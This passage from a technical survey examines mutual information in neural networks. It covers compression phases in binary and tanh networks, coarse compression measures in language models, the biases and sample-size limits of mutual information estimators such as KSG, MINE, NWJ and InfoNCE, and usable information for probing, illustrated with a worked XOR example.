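Every layer had a fitting phase, and the output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed, and only with tanh. Wider networks lost no information even at low precision. A layer of three 8-bit units has 2²⁴ possible states, enough for each of the 4,096 inputs to have its own. Any compression there means that different inputs ended up in the same state.

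Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Compression in tanh networks also occurs when the rounding is part of the network, so it was not purely an artefact of binning the activations afterwards. But as the critics had argued, compression depends on the activation function and is not a general feature of training.

### Binary networks and the limits of counting

Quantisation removes the need to choose bins, but researchers often have only a sample of the possible inputs. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) examined when such a sample is large enough. They used networks whose fully connected hidden layers output only 0 or 1, so a layer of D units can produce at most k = 2ᴰ activation patterns.

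They estimated entropy with the plug-in method, which counts how often each pattern occurs and treats the observed frequencies as probabilities:

Ĥ(T) = −Σ (nₜ/N) log₂(nₜ/N),

where nₜ is the number of times pattern t occurs among N samples. If all N samples have different patterns, the formula gives log₂ N, and it can never give more. Past that point the estimate reflects the size of the sample.

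To demonstrate this, Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent random bits, for which they knew the true entropy. The estimate began to fall short at seven or eight bits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits, whereas the true entropy of 20 fair bits is 20 bits.

They chose layers by requiring the number of samples, N, to be of the order of k²/(log k)², where k is the number of possible activation patterns. That allows about seven binary units for 800 samples and about ten for 10,000. The rule is cautious because it marks the point where the plug-in method stops being the best available, which comes before its errors become large. Under a standard approximation, the method underestimates entropy by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits on average, which is 0.07 bits for ten units and 10,000 samples.

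Earlier studies went far beyond this range. One estimated the entropy of 20-unit binary layers, which have about a million possible patterns, from 60,000 images. Nothnagel and Geiger also criticise the 8-bit study by Lorenzen and colleagues, and calculate that a layer of eight 8-bit units would need about 10³⁵ samples. This objection applies to the study's MNIST experiment if the images are treated as a sample from a larger population, but not to the 12-bit task when the calculation includes all 4,096 inputs.

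Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks, three for each of 125 set-ups. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Each network trained for 3,000 epochs, many of them with weight decay, which penalises large weights. They estimated information only in the smallest layers, most of which had ten units. For the 12-bit task, they included two layers, of eight and ten units, that they flagged as outside the reliable range.

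Late compression was common. In a large majority of the experiments, a layer's average information about the input over the last 50 epochs was at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which suggests that its activation patterns had mostly collapsed to one per digit.

This measure is broader than the original idea of a compression phase. It is positive whenever information peaks before the end of training, even if information is rising again in the last epochs, as in one FashionMNIST network. In the networks the paper shows in detail, the peak came in the first epoch. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that random weights give random binary patterns, which differ widely between inputs. In a tanh network, small random weights give activations near zero, which fall into a few bins. Whether information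 rises at the start of training can therefore depend on how the network represents its initial activations.

Compression had no consistent link with generalisation. The table gives the rank correlation between the last hidden layer's final information about the input and the network's validation accuracy. A negative value means networks with more compressed representations tended to be more accurate.

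| Architecture | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Wide first layer, then three layers of 20 units and one of 10 | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Small network of 50, 10 and 10 units | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Hourglass | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Of the 19 correlations across the four datasets, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant. The sign varied more with the architecture than with which of the two image datasets was used.

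Some of the positive values arise because the bottleneck and hourglass networks have a narrow layer, whose width the experimenters varied from 2 to 10 units. A layer of two binary units can produce only four patterns, so the layers after it can distinguish at most four of the ten classes, and information and accuracy fall together.

Nothnagel and Geiger make the related point that I(X;T) can be low because a representation has shed irrelevant detail or because it has lost what the task needs. These networks are small, so the results don't show whether compression helps in large ones, but they do show that more compression does not always mean better generalisation.

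### Compression in language models

Counting patterns doesn't work for a language model's hidden states, because they have so many thousands of coordinates that every state has its own pattern. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used a much coarser measure and concluded that language models learn an optimal lossy compression of their training data. Lossy compression discards detail, as the JPEG format does with images.

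Their estimator is a soft form of binning:

1. Scale each hidden state z to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions w₁, …, w₁₀₀ and compute the cosine of the angle between z and each of them.
3. Turn the cosines into weights that add up to one, pᵢ(z) = exp(cos(z,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z,wⱼ)/ε), where a smaller ε concentrates the weight on the nearest directions.
4. Average the weights over all token positions and take the entropy of the result. Do the same separately for the positions that share a label, such as the same current token.
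5. Subtract the average entropy within labels from the overall entropy, divide by log 100, and average over the layers.

The scale depends on the number of directions and the value of ε. To make models of different widths comparable, Conklin and colleagues set ε to about 1/√(2d ln 100) for states with d coordinates, which is roughly 0.005 for d = 4,096. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the values slightly but not the overall pattern.

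The result equals the mutual information between the label and one direction drawn at random for each state, with probabilities pᵢ(z), rather than between the label and the exact state. It therefore cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits in any layer. By the data processing inequality, it also cannot exceed the information that the exact states carry about the label in the same sample.

A whole prompt almost never recurs, so the labels have to be short. Conklin and colleagues "back off" to the current token, or to the last two, three or four tokens. They use "complexity" for the information about these tokens and "expressivity" for the information about the same number of tokens that follow. Most estimates use 10,000 passages from C4, with up to 512 tokens of context.

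They followed training using the saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open language models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity first rose. As the loss levelled off, complexity fell while expressivity stayed about the same, at least with single-token labels. With labels of three or four tokens, both fell. Text from two other sources gave the same two phases. (The paper describes Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original networks as trained on MNIST, but their information planes came from the 12-bit task.)

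The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model did not compress much, and Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty compressing. But in Pythia, another open family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did compress, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model, so the effect may depend on the amount of data relative to the model's size.

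The study then compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. With single-token labels, the rank correlations were as follows.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
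| Information about which of two responses people preferred | 0.76 |

The ratio did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07), but preference information did (0.39). These correlations suggest that the measures capture something relevant to performance, but the 47 models are far from independent, because models from one family share training data, design and often a tokenizer. A different tokenizer also changes the labels, and therefore the quantity being compared.

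### What "optimal compression" means here

Conklin and colleagues define "optimality" as the ratio of expressivity, I(Y;Z), to complexity, I(X;Z), where X is the recent context, Y the following text and Z the hidden state. A model with a value of 1 lies on the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), which they use in place of the true information bottleneck curve. That curve gives the most information about Y that any representation can have for a given amount about X. They acknowledge that the line is a looser bound than the true curve, which they could not compute for large vocabularies.

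The difference can be large. Let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of X that flips with probability 0.1. Keeping X exactly gives 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y. Noisy copies of X do a little better per bit, but no representation computed from X can have more than 0.64 bits about Y for each bit about X, so even the best possible one would look far from optimal by the simplified standard. The true curve follows the line when X determines Y, as in the classification tasks that Kolchinsky and colleagues studied, but the current word does not determine the next one.

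With shortened contexts, the line is not a strict limit. The inequality I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) requires that Z depend on Y only through X. That holds if X is the entire preceding text, but if X is only the current token, the hidden state Z also contains information from earlier tokens that can help predict Y. Suppose every passage ends in the same token and an earlier word determines what comes next. The current token then has zero entropy, so complexity is 0, but expressivity can be positive. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the line. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from sparse data, but crossing would be possible even with unlimited data.

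Sparse data creates a second problem, similar to the saturation of the plug-in estimate. Suppose each four-token context and each four-token continuation occurs only once in the sample. Every label then covers a single state, so the average entropy within labels is the same for X and Y. Complexity and expressivity are therefore equal, and their ratio is exactly 1 for any model. This is an extreme case, since real text repeats some phrases, but longer labels move the estimates towards it. Conklin and colleagues found that models come closer to the line as the labels get longer. They interpret this as pressure to represent tokens in context, but sparse data could explain at least part of the trend.

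Late in the training of the larger OLMo2 models, the broad directions of hidden states distinguish the current token less well relative to the following one. Models whose hidden states distinguish the following token better relative to the current one also tend to score higher on benchmarks. These results support a narrower claim than optimal compression.

### Lossy compression and lossless hidden states

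This finding is compatible with the theorem that, for almost all weights, a language model's last hidden state identifies the whole prompt. The theorem is about exact states and complete prompts, whereas Conklin and colleagues replace the state with a noisy choice among 100 directions and the prompt with its last few tokens.

The second measure is coarse. Among the finished models, the highest complexity with single-token labels was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is log₂ 100 bits. That is about 1 bit per layer, whereas identifying a random token from Llama's vocabulary takes roughly 17 bits. If a hidden state held only 1 bit about its own token, the SipIt algorithm could not have recovered exact prompts from trained models' states.

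The binned and exact values can both be right for the same network. In the tanh neuron, the value computed with four bins falls from 1.81 bits to 1 as w goes from 1 to 10, while the exact value stays at 3. Similarly, training can bring the states for different tokens closer together in direction without making any two equal. The forgetting in the title of *Learning is Forgetting* is a loss of separation at one scale, so it is not evidence that someone with the model's weights could not recover the text.

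### Choosing a scale

A coarse-grained estimate is informative when the scale is chosen for a reason and the conclusion does not depend on the scale's exact value. The following procedure checks both conditions.

1. *State the inputs and the ceiling.* For N equally likely examples, the ceiling is log₂ N. An estimate close to it mostly reflects the size of the dataset. If the examples stand for a larger population, check how the estimate changes with N.
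2. *Fix the scale for a stated reason.* If the network runs with 8-bit activations, use those values. If the question is what survives noise added for privacy, use that noise. If the question is what the later layers need, add increasing amounts of noise to the layer while the network runs, and take the largest amount that leaves its accuracy almost unchanged.
3. *Vary the scale.* Repeat the estimate with bins or noise several times finer and several times coarser, and report the whole curve. In the tanh neuron, the claim that information first rises and then falls holds for 4 and 16 bins and fails for 2 and 64. It is a claim about a range of scales and should name that range.
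4. *Check for a change of units.* Measure the average size of the activations at each checkpoint. If it grows during training, repeat the estimate with the noise or bin width in proportion to it. A trend that disappears came from the growth of the activations.
5. *Compare with an untrained network.* Use the same architecture, inputs and scale, and several random initialisations. A random transformer's hidden states already carry coarse information about the current token, because the residual stream starts from that token's embedding. Only the difference from the untrained network can be credited to training.

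## Estimating mutual information from samples

When a representation Z is noisy, binned or quantised, its mutual information with the input X is finite. Researchers who cannot run every possible input must estimate it from N sampled pairs (x, z). Counting how often each pattern occurs works only for small discrete layers, because with larger ones the estimate levels off near log₂ N bits. For larger representations, researchers use the distances between samples, train a network to predict or match inputs, or fit a model of the whole distribution.

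Some of these methods underestimate mutual information and others overestimate it, so their estimates support different claims. An estimate that can only be too low can support the claim that Z retains information about X, but not the claim that Z has lost information.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced the best-known distance method, the KSG estimator, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). It works as follows.

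1. For each sample i, find the k nearest other samples, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in X and in Z.
2. Draw the smallest box around sample i that contains these k neighbours. Count the samples whose x falls within the box's extent in X, whatever their z, and call this number n_x(i). Count n_z(i) in the same way.
3. Compute Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − 1/k − (1/N) Σ [ψ(n_x(i)) + ψ(n_z(i))], where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The result is in nats.

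If X and Z are unrelated, many samples are close in one variable and far apart in the other, so both counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If they are strongly related, few samples besides the k neighbours fall within either extent.

The counts can never be smaller than k, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k. With 10,000 samples and k = 3, the limit is 11.5 bits, even if the true value is infinite. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information. They attribute this to the method's assumption that samples are spread evenly inside each box. When Z is nearly a function of X, the samples lie along a thin curve and most of the box is empty. Their correction fits a smaller, rotated box to the neighbours.

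High dimension is a separate problem because it can make the KSG estimate converge very slowly. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that the estimate converges to the true value as N grows. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of coordinates of X and Z together. At that rate, halving the bias with 20 coordinates takes about a million times as many samples, and a language model's hidden state has thousands of coordinates.

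### Lower bounds from a decoder or a critic

A second approach trains a decoder, a model q(x|z) that assigns a probability to each possible input given the representation. Any decoder gives the Barber–Agakov bound,

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(X|Z)].

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show that a decoder's lower bound falls short of the true mutual information by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of X given Z and the decoder's. A poor decoder therefore makes the bound too low, although sampling error can still make an estimate from fresh data too high.

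The quantity −E[log q(X|Z)] is the decoder's average loss, or cross-entropy. By the same inequality, H(X|Z) is at most this loss, which a researcher can measure without knowing H(X).

If X is an image, a decoder that assigns probabilities to whole inputs can be hard to build. The alternative is a critic, a network T(x,z) that scores how well an input and a representation match. Researchers train it on real pairs and on false pairs, which combine one sample's input with another's representation. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, in nats, is

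I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − log E_false[e^T].

MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a critic to maximise the right-hand side of the inequality. It holds for any critic if the two averages are exact, but Poole and colleagues point out that the value computed from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it biases the estimate upward.

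The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − E_false[e^(T−1)].

On fresh samples, this estimate is a lower bound on average, but a single estimate can be far off in either direction. The average of e^T depends on rare false pairs with very high scores, which a sample usually misses. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that even with the best possible critic, the estimate's variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n for n false pairs, where I is the true value in nats. With 10,000 false pairs, the standard deviation is at least about 0.5 bits when the true value is 10 bits, and at least about 15 bits when it is 20. The same variance bound applies to MINE when n is large.

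Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips extreme scores in the subtracted term, which is averaged over false pairs. This reduces variance, but clipping high scores makes that term smaller, so the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a family of bounds that runs from Donsker–Varadhan, the tightest for a given critic, to NWJ, the loosest.

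InfoNCE gives up range in return for stability. It takes K real pairs at a time and tests whether the critic can match each input to its own representation:

I(X;Z) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log ( e^T(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,zⱼ)) ) ].

The numerator is one of the K terms in the denominator's sum, so the ratio is at most K and the estimate is at most log K. With batches of 128 pairs, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 7 bits. Raising this limit by one bit requires doubling the batch size, which quadruples the number of comparisons.

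### Generative estimators

A generative estimator models the distributions themselves. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Z, then subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because a poor model of X alone makes the estimate too high and a poor model of X given Z makes it too low.

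They compared this difference-of-entropies estimator with the critic methods on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using batches of 128. They tuned every method against the true mutual information, so the estimates in the table, converted from nats to bits, are best cases.

| Method | True value 6.0 | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 3.9 | 14.8 | 89.4 |
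| MINE | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| NWJ | 2.9 | 13.3 | 72.8 |
| InfoNCE | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian model | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic model | 6.0 | 26.6 | 150.3 |

The Gaussian model benefits from having the right form for these data, but the logistic model did just as well with the wrong form.

A newer generative method, MINDE, uses diffusion models. It gradually adds noise to x and trains a network to predict the score at each noise level t, which is the direction in which the noisy data's log-density rises fastest. The network predicts this once with z as an extra input and once without. The estimate adds up the squared differences between the two scores:

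I(X;Z) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖s(x_t,t|z) − s(x_t,t)‖² dt,

where g(t) sets how fast the noise grows. Errors in the learned scores can push the result either way. The integral also starts at a small positive noise level, so it misses any information carried by finer detail.

### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos proved that sample size limits the lower bound on mutual information that any estimator can guarantee with high confidence. Suppose a method takes N samples and, for every distribution, returns a number that is no greater than the true mutual information with 99% probability. If N is at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 samples, this limit is about 34 bits.

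Guaranteed lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two arbitrary distributions have a stricter limit of ln N nats, about 13 bits for 10,000 samples. Critic methods express mutual information as such a divergence, and *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) draws the same conclusion for them. Twenty tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary carry about 17 bits each, or 340 bits in total. Even under the looser limit, a guaranteed lower bound of 340 bits would require about 10⁵⁰ samples.

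A simplified version of the argument shows why. If we draw ten billion prompts from the real distribution and fix them as a list, a sample of 10,000 from the list almost never contains the same entry twice, so it looks just like a sample from the real distribution. But a random entry from the list has at most 33.2 bits of entropy, so its mutual information with anything is at most 33.2 bits. A method that is reliable for every distribution must be reliable for the list. Since samples from the two look the same, its estimates must stay below about 33 bits on the real distribution too.

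The limit disappears when the researcher generates the prompts and so knows H(X). To use the decoder bound, the researcher then needs only the decoder's average loss, which they can estimate well from an ordinary sample. Suppose each prompt is twenty random tokens, with 339 bits of entropy, and a decoder's loss on 10,000 fresh prompts averages 10 bits. Mixing a 1% uniform guess into the decoder's probabilities keeps every loss below 346 bits. The standard confidence interval that McAllester and Stratos give for bounded losses is then about ±6 bits at 99% confidence, so the mutual information is at least 320 bits.

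For text from a corpus, H(X) is unknown and the limit applies again. The decoder's loss is still a valid upper bound on H(X|Z), so it is safer to report the loss than an estimate of I(X;Z).

### What a decoder's accuracy proves

A decoder that only names its best guess also gives a bound. Suppose the input is one of 1,024 equally likely prompts, Z is a noisy copy of a hidden state, and the decoder names the right prompt in 95% of trials with fresh noise. To turn its guesses into probabilities, assign 0.95 to the named prompt and divide the remaining 0.05 equally among the other 1,023. The average loss is

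0.95 log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 log₂(1023/0.05) ≈ 0.79 bits.

So H(X|Z) is at most 0.79 bits, and I(X;Z) is at least 10 − 0.79 = 9.21 bits. The general rule is Fano's inequality,

H(X|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where e is the error rate, M is the number of possible inputs and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability e.

The accuracy is an estimate. If it comes from 1,000 trials, two standard errors are 1.4 percentage points, and reducing the accuracy by that much, to 93.6%, lowers the bound to about 9.0 bits. Using the decoder's probabilities can raise the bound. If the decoder gives its top two prompts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the right prompt is always one of them, the loss falls to 0.29 bits and the bound rises to 9.71 bits.

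Fresh noise matters because a lookup table can store the exact states of a deterministic network on a fixed list of prompts. In that case no estimate is needed, because checking which prompts produce the same state gives the exact mutual information.

If a decoder fails to recover the input from a representation Z, Z may still contain that information. Chance accuracy only gives a lower bound of zero on the mutual information, which holds for every representation. For example, if Z were the prompt encrypted with a fixed key, it would determine the prompt exactly, but an ordinary trained decoder would still do no better than chance. Badger's low recovery rates on long prompts therefore don't show that the information is missing. A deliberately restricted decoder tests instead what information is easy to extract.

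### Which estimators fail where

In July 2026, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic and diffusion estimators on data with known mutual information in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. Their synthetic data included Gaussian, heavy-tailed, discrete and strongly curved distributions, with one to three coordinates per variable and true mutual information from 0 to about 14 bits. They found that no estimator performed best in every case.

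On these low-dimensional data, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the critic methods, especially when the true value was high, and took much less computing time. With more coordinates and 100,000 samples, the diffusion method came closest to the true value. For two 64-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true value of 185 bits, its MINDE-C version estimated about 144 bits. The estimate can be far above log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits because the method gives no guarantee and relies on the data being smooth. With small samples, it tended to overestimate.

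In the same test, the estimate depended on how the data were expressed. Applying an invertible transformation to each coordinate to make the Gaussian variables uniform left the true mutual information at 185 bits, but the estimate fell to about 72 bits.

Foresti and colleagues also paired images of the same class, so the two images shared only the class label. With ten classes, the true mutual information is 3.3 bits. The table shows the size of the error in bits for raw MNIST images and for CIFAR-10 images that a separate network first reduced to 16 or 512 numbers.

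| Estimator | MNIST, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Did not finish | 0.00 | Did not finish |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| NWJ | 1.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| InfoNCE | Did not finish | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE-C | 0.74 | 0.17 | Numerically unstable |

The critic methods also failed on CIFAR-10's raw pixels, so the good results depended on the first network having already extracted the relevant features. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data before estimating mutual information, even with neural estimators. Compressing each variable separately cannot increase their mutual information, by the data processing inequality, so a lower bound for the compressed data is also a lower bound for the original data.

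### When low-dimensional structure helps

The number of coordinates matters less if only a few underlying factors connect X and Z. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tested this with ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables that shared 4 bits in total. Two fixed random networks turned each set of ten into 500 numbers. A procedure based on InfoNCE gave an estimate close to 4 bits from 256 samples.

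When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 factors, the method recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 factors, the estimate stayed far too low because each factor carried only 0.008 bits, too weak a relationship to distinguish from chance. For Gaussian data, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any relationship grows roughly as the square of the number of factors divided by the mutual information.

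Their procedure adds three safeguards to an ordinary critic method.

- *Stopping.* During training, the estimate on the training data keeps rising as the critic memorises its samples, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. They select the moment when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that moment.
- *Critic size.* The critic reduces X and Z to short vectors before comparing them. They lengthen these vectors until the estimate stops rising.
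- *Sample size.* They repeat the estimate on the whole dataset, on halves, on thirds and so on down to tenths. If the results lie close to a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, they extend the line to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data. If not, they report that the estimate has failed.

For pairs of distorted MNIST digits that shared only their class, the mutual information estimated from 16,384 samples was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of 3.32 bits.

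The training estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues justify reporting it by assuming that the trained critic is close to the best possible one, and they write that the procedure never significantly overestimated the mutual information. However, SMILE with the same stopping rule gave far too high an estimate of a true value of 8 bits as the sample grew. A version that also added noise to the critic's short vectors stayed accurate.

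These experiments cover values up to about 10 bits. The procedure might therefore suit estimating, for example, how much information two models' noisy activations share about a prompt's topic, but not how much of a long prompt a hidden state retains.

### Checks that expose a bad estimate

The most direct check is to run the estimator on data whose mutual information is known, with the same number of samples and coordinates as the real data. For Gaussian variables correlated in pairs, the true value is −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²), where ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i. Cubing one variable doesn't change the true value, so it should not change the estimate. In Song and Ermon's tests, a generative estimator was the most accurate method on Gaussian data but did poorly after cubing.

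A more realistic test uses real activations. It pairs the activations from two prompts chosen independently on the same topic, which is picked uniformly at random from ten. If each activation identifies the topic, the true mutual information between the paired activations is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

Shuffling the pairs should bring any estimate close to zero. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after shuffling, an error small enough for the first estimate to remain meaningful. MINDE-J, a second version of the diffusion method in the 2026 benchmark, failed this check. Its estimate for unrelated CIFAR-10 pairs was off by 5.9 bits, more than the 3.3 bits that the paired images could share.

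An estimate should also level off as the sample grows. If an InfoNCE estimate rises by one bit each time the batch size K doubles, it is tracking its upper bound of log K. A KSG estimate that rises with log N is likewise limited by the sample size N.

Other checks use rules that mutual information must obey. Song and Ermon ran such checks on images, and no method passed them all. They let Y be the top rows of an image X, then added a second copy of the image to X and a smaller strip of it to Y. Neither addition provides new information, so the estimate should stay the same, but MINE failed this test on MNIST and the generative estimator failed it on CIFAR-10. Another test used two independent images, which should double the estimate. The generative estimate nearly doubled, while the estimates from critic methods barely rose unless Y contained very few rows.

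The data processing inequality provides a similar check across a network's layers, as long as the noise is part of the network as it runs. If the noise is added only for the analysis, one can apply the check to the noisy copy of the activations. For example, deleting half of its coordinates must not raise the estimate. If a valid lower bound gives 6 bits at the first layer of a noisy feed-forward network and 8 bits at the second, the first bound is at least 2 bits too low, because the second layer cannot have gained information about the input. 8 bits is therefore a valid lower bound for both layers.

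## Measuring what a limited decoder can extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that mutual information is the same whether or not a model has learned any grammar. It therefore cannot support the conclusion that a model encodes grammar. Researchers often draw this conclusion when a probe can predict each word's part of speech from the activations, because they treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of how much the model represents.

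### Why total information does not depend on the model

Pimentel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from Google that computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence. They assumed that no two words in context get exactly the same vector, which is almost certain for the same reason that language models are injective. The vectors R then determine the sentence S, and the model computes R from S. For any property T, the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

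I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S).

Therefore I(T;R) = I(T;S), and a BERT with random weights would give the same value. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which replacing each sentence with a different whole number leaves the mutual information with any property of the sentence unchanged.

A probe's average loss is an upper bound on H(T|R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the strongest probe available, against the common advice to keep probes simple. But a stronger probe only brings the estimate closer to I(T;S), which is a property of language. They accepted this and concluded that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the representations.

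Their experiments in eleven languages showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate they trained 50 multi-layer probes and kept the best. In English, a part-of-speech tag has 3.61 bits of entropy, and the best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's. BERT did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. The true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, because a word's BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there.

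Supporters of simple probes have the opposite worry, that a strong probe can succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels can memorise them, so its success on grammar is weaker evidence about the model. Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language. But they agreed that a simple probe can reveal whether information is in a form that later computation can easily use, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

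### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition earlier that year. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of functions that a predictor may use. Each function f takes an observation x and returns a probability for every value of the target Y. It can also make a prediction with no observation, written ∅. The entropies are the lowest average losses that the family can reach:

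H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)],

where inf, the greatest lower bound, runs over all f in V. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must let the predictor ignore the observation, as a linear probe can by setting its weights to zero. Usable information is then never negative, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. Classification probes use a smaller family, but it can usually still produce any constant prediction. When it can, H_V(Y) = H(Y), usable information lies between zero and I(X;Y), and enlarging the family never lowers it.

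For continuous targets, usable information can exceed mutual information. Suppose the predictor returns a Gaussian with a fixed variance of ½ and a mean that is a linear function of x. Xu and colleagues show that usable information, in nats, is then R² times the variance of Y, where R² is the fraction of the variance that linear regression explains. If Y is a length, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies this value by 10,000. Many probing studies instead report R², which doesn't depend on the unit.

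*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information has a direction, which is why the arrow in the notation matters. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no fast method is known for recovering them from their product. So if V contains only fast algorithms, the primes have a lot of usable information about the product, but the product seems to have almost none about the primes.

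Usable information also has a version for single examples, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses. It is the logarithm of the probability that the best predictor assigns to the correct answer when given the input, minus the logarithm of that probability without the input. If the input lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the value is −1 bit. Individual values can be negative, although their average, the usable information, cannot.

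Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues proved that if the losses are bounded, the error typically falls as 1/√N for N samples. Their error bound for linear prediction doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, only on the lengths of the vectors, but it is loose. If inputs and targets have length at most 1, the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 0.5 nats, yet 10,000 samples only guarantee an error below 0.41 nats with 99% confidence. With a million samples, the bound falls to 0.04 nats.

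### The XOR of two bits

Let the representation be the pair of fair bits (B1, B2) and the target their XOR. The pair determines the target, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe, here a logistic regression, predicts that the XOR is 1 with probability

σ(w₁B1 + w₂B2 + c),

where σ is the sigmoid function.

With all three parameters at zero, every prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. The predictions are too high by 0.5 for the inputs 00 and 11 and too low by 0.5 for 01 and 10. These errors cancel over all four inputs, over the two inputs with B1 = 1, and over the two with B2 = 1. The slope of the loss is therefore zero in all three parameters. Because the loss is convex, this is its minimum, so

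I_V(X→Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A linear classifier can still have an accuracy well above chance. If it predicts 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, it is right for three of the four inputs, or 75%. But logistic regression cannot use this rule to lower its average loss, because it would have to assign a high probability to the wrong answer for 11.

Now suppose a layer adds a unit that computes ReLU(B1 + B2 − 1), which is 1 only for the input 11. The XOR equals B1 + B2 minus twice this unit, so a linear probe can predict it, with a loss that approaches zero as the probe's weights are scaled up. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1.

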